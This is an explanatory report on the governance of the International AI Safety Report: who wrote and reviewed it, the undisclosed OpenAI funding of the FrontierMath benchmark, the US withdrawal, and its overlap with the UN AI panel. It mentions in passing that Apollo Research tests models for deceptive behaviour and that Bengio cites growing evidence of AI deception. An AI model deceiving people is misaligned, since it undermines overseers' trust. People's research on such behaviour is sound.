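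The report notes that two advisers, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, contributed before taking up roles at Meta and EqualyzAI respectively, but it does not date either move. Meta was also one of the 14 companies that reviewed the report. OpenAI did not review it, although the writers relied on OpenAI's tests in the section on loss of control and Bengio's late note was about its o3 model. The report does not print the reviewers' comments, so outsiders cannot check what the companies asked for or what they got. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member, told Silicon Republic that industry and government groups had given feedback, but that the aim was to look at the risks "from a purely scientific perspective".

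A more awkward case concerns FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, created the test, and two of the writers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, worked there. OpenAI paid for it. The order of events matters here:

- In November 2024, Epoch announced the test without naming OpenAI as its funder. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.
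- On 5 December, the report's writers finished.
- On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, and Epoch disclosed the funding the same day, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI*. The model scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0.
- In January 2025, critics complained that OpenAI also had access to the problems. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, covered the row on 21 January.
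- On 29 January, the UK published the report.

Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch was allowed to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. More than 60 still did not know after the o3 announcement, according to an Epoch contractor's post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu publicly admitted that Epoch had made mistakes.

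In his note, Bengio plots the FrontierMath scores and credits Epoch, but does not mention who paid for the test. The funding had been public for over five weeks by publication day, and he was still working on the note in January, so he had time to add a sentence. There is no evidence that Besiroglu or Ho influenced the note, and OpenAI's access to the problems does not show that it trained o3 on them. Readers would still have wanted to know who paid, because Bengio uses o3's scores as evidence that progress may accelerate.

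To flag company research, the report puts an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published and any preprint for which at least half the authors work at one. The rule does not cover funding, so a test that a non-profit built with OpenAI's money would get no asterisk. According to its page *Our funding*, Epoch AI also did consulting work in 2024/25 for DSIT, the department that published the report. The page does not give the subject of the work.

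### Who criticised the selection?

No critic appears to have objected in print to a particular writer or adviser. The most detailed criticism of the group as a whole came from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024). They praised the Interim Report for drawing on writers from varied institutions, regions and fields, but found the process "not wholly inclusive". Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the public had no way to submit views. They also said that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the government's statement that the Chair and panel had agreed the rules, unless the UK drafted them and the others accepted them.

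Some of these critics had worked on the project themselves. One co-author, Kwan Yee Ng, was a writer on both editions, and Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, is listed in the secretariat of the 2025 report. The paper warns that its many authors did not all agree with every point. The critics also saw why the organisers might have kept the group small, since including more governments slows a report and makes it easier for politics to weaken it. They proposed two reports, a broad one that governments negotiate through the United Nations and a faster one that independent scientists lead, with more countries involved than the UK had managed to include.

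Neither Bengio nor the secretariat seems to have published a direct reply. The full edition's larger group and wider outside review addressed part of the complaint. But the new writers were all based in North America or Europe, except Girish Sastry, whom the report lists as independent.

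## Who has led the reports since January 2025?

Bengio has chaired every report in the series, but a largely new team has written them since January 2025. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national institute for computer science, took over from Mindermann and Privitera. Clare and Prunkl led the writing of two short Key Updates in October and November 2025, and of the second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, shortly before India's AI Impact Summit.

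### The 2026 team

The table compares the contributors' page of the 2025 report with the one in the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

| Role | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bengio | Bengio |
| Leaders of the writing | Mindermann, Privitera | Clare, Prunkl |
| Other writers | 28 | 31 |
| Advisers to the Chair | 0 | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 32 |
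| Secretariat | 10 | 14 |

The two advisers to the Chair are Mindermann and Privitera. According to a note on the page, they advised Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the team. Both Key Updates list each of them as "Interim Lead 2026", so they probably ran the early work on the new edition until Clare and Prunkl took charge. There appears to be no published explanation for the handover.

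The new team also has more layers, with three chapter leads and four core writers under the two lead writers. Of the seven chapter leads and core writers, only Philip Fox had worked on the 2025 report. Half of the other 24 writers had written for that report, including Sayash Kapoor, Anson Ho and Kwan Yee Ng.

Some of the turnover probably follows from a change of scope. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The specialists in energy use (Emma Strubell), privacy (Tobin South) and copyright (Shayne Longpre) are not on the new list of writers, though South commented informally on a draft. The newcomers include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and two researchers from Forethought, which studies how the world might handle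 very advanced AI.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the report was narrowed because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement broader efforts such as the United Nations' new scientific panel. Both reasons are sensible, but the change also gives a larger share of the report to the risks that worry Bengio most. Seoighe, who had asked for a broader report, got some of what he wanted, since the new edition has a section on human autonomy and covers institutional as well as technical ways to manage risk.

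The senior advisers changed less. Of the 32 on the 2025 report, 23 stayed and nine left, including Dawn Song, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi. All nine had left by October, when the first Key Update listed only the other 23. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined after the second update. Hinton and Russell remain, as do Narayanan and Acemoglu, so Bengio did not use the reduction to remove advisers who disagree with him.

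The outside review grew again, to 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. This time the list includes OpenAI but not the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The 2026 report's headcount is as imprecise as its predecessor's. Bengio credits "over 100 experts", but the preprint lists 92 authors, the same number as the Chair, the panel, the writers and both kinds of adviser combined. Including the secretariat makes the total 106.

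### Why there were two reports between editions

Bengio had covered o3 by himself, in a signed note to the 2025 report. The Key Updates gave a team a regular way to cover such developments. In the foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too fast for one publication a year, since significant changes could happen within months or even weeks.

One set of tests measures the longest software or reasoning tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need for them. In a year, that length had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours. By October, the January report's account of what AI could do on its own was badly out of date.

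The first update covered capabilities and what they meant for several risks. The second covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. Clare and Prunkl wrote the first with 16 others and the second with 11, counting Mindermann and Privitera both times. The seven people who became chapter leads and core writers for the full 2026 edition had worked on both updates.

The shorter reports apparently had a lighter outside review. The first thanks five people by name for support and comments, and the second, by Bengio and the same senior advisers, thanks three. Neither lists companies or civil society groups as reviewers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for faster publication, as long as readers don't assume that an update was reviewed as thoroughly as a full edition.

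### The United States and the 2026 report

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the panel for the 2025 report. By 4 July 2025 the US had a different nominee, Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, according to the UK government's list of members. The Trump administration had taken office in January, so it seems to have kept the American seat at first. (Australia and the Philippines had vacancies on the same list. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, later took Australia's seat, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).)

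The Key Updates of October and November 2025 still describe a panel from 30 countries. In February 2026, the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gave the number as 29. The US is the only country from the 2025 panel that is missing. The official description of the panel, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is accurate only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN as well as the 29 countries.

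Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason is unclear. American officials may have disliked something in the text or wanted less to do with international projects in general. The US had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before.

The US may have withdrawn from the safety report for reasons like those it gave for opposing the UN's AI panel. When the UN appointed the panel that February, the US representative objected that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. She also complained about how the UN had chosen the members. But the UN panel is a new intergovernmental body, whereas Britain commissioned the safety report and no government has a veto over it, so the objection to the panel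 doesn't settle why the US withdrew from the report.

The 2024 rules do not mention signatures, so the "signing" that the US declined presumably meant letting the report list the country among its backers. A government that does so is saying little more than that it nominated someone, that this person commented on a draft, and that the exercise is worthwhile. It doesn't accept the findings or promise to act on them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

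The US had already given its comments, so its withdrawal probably did little harm to the text. At least 11 of the writers work at American institutions, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. The greater loss is political, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and some do so energetically. Antonio Krüger, the German member and head of DFKI, Germany's main AI research centre, used the launch to call for a German AI safety institute that would continuously advise the federal government, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. China stayed on the panel, but no American official now has the job of promoting the findings in the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

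### Who should run it permanently?

The UK had promised to run the secretariat until there was agreement on a permanent host. It was still doing so for the 2026 edition, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). The only visible change is that more of the secretariat's staff came from Mila, in Montréal, which supplied two of the ten on the 2025 report and five of the 14 on the next one.

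The fullest public treatment of the question is still the August 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford, whose criticisms of the Interim Report have already come up. Pouget and colleagues wrote it after a private workshop that July. They argued that no single institution could do the whole job, because the things people want from such a report conflict:

- Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce, but their involvement costs speed and independence.
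- A broad scope would interest more countries, many of which care more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. It would also give them more to quarrel over.
- Relying on peer-reviewed research improves rigour, but it leaves out much of the newest evidence, some of which AI companies keep to themselves.

That is why they wanted two reports. The broad one, at the UN, would cover benefits as well as risks. It would take years, but the negotiation between governments would be useful because the officials involved would also be making AI policy. The independent one would come out at least once a year and cover only risks from advanced AI. It would succeed Bengio's report and have a permanent home and long-term funding.

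They used four criteria to assess three possible hosts for the independent report. One criterion was robustness, meaning the ability to continue through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
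| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and contacts in the AI companies, but they were young, and only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up. China had not. The OECD had long experience of producing yearly expert reports, but its 38 mostly rich members decide by consensus, and China is not a member. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, had the widest reach and was the least politically controversial. But it raises money project by project, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it could get as much from companies as a government body could.

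Their rating of "strong" for the institutes' robustness now looks optimistic. They reasoned that a small group of friendly countries doing technical work was unlikely to have a dramatic falling-out. Eighteen months later the US, which was to lead the network's first big meeting, declined to back a technical report run by one of its closest allies. The robustness criterion was meant to cover this sort of dispute, though the dispute doesn't prove that a network would have failed as host.

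Pouget and colleagues also recommended keeping the British arrangement until a replacement was ready, and the UK has followed that part of their advice. Several of them have helped to keep it going. Claire Dennis stayed in the secretariat for the first Key Update but not the second. Scott Singer, another co-author, joined the writers for the 2026 edition.

### Bengio's second panel

The UN set up its own process, though not the one Pouget and colleagues wanted. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General picked its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. On 3 March 2026 they elected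 Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

Members of the UN panel write as individuals, and neither governments nor UN officials approve their findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this design because they thought a purely scientific panel inside the UN might water down the material on AI risks and still miss the political benefit of having governments negotiate the text. There are now two reports, as they hoped, but scientists lead both, and Bengio chairs or co-chairs each one.

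In principle, the safety report covers emerging risks from general-purpose AI and ways of managing them, while the UN panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These include many of the subjects that Bengio removed from the safety report.

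The two projects still overlap considerably. Both assess where AI capabilities are heading and how people might manage the risks. In the UN's press release, Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm, subjects the safety report also covers. The projects also share people. Amandeep Singh Gill, who was on the 2025 report's panel for the UN, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, and some of Bengio's colleagues at Mila contributed to that panel's first report. Governments did not want Gill's office to run the secretariat alone and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

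Bengio has the final say over the safety report, but his power at the UN is less clear. He co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa, and the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it should make its rules of procedure. The panel's first report does not explain how members decide on the content when they cannot agree, which Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticised.

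In 2025 he also became scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. He now describes himself as an adviser to Mila. The Key Updates and the 2026 report list LawZero beside his name. The affiliation may be relevant to readers because the reports assess which safety techniques work, and LawZero is developing one.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

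People began to question the UN panel's independence before it had published anything. According to the UN's record of the debate, Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the members, and objected that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state bank. The panel also includes people who work at large AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, for example, among the members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a different approach to industry, with a separate advisory council for companies and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group.

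The preliminary report listed four funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts. That July, Tech Policy Press pointed out that naming donors does not explain how the panel manages their influence. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, which partly addresses this concern.

The most serious allegation came on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a panel's work more carefully, but it does not establish that a donor changed any of the findings.

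It is also not evidence that donors influenced the 2025 safety report. The UK government commissioned that report and paid Mila for work on it more than a year before the UN panel had any members. Critics of the report or the panel will probably bring up the other, since Bengio has a role in both.

### Is there a third edition?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a third edition or of its chair or host. The first two came out in January 2025 and February 2026, so the next would come out in early 2027 if the project keeps the same schedule. Bengio's term on the UN panel would not prevent him from chairing it, since he was already on that panel during most of the safety report's 2026 publicity.
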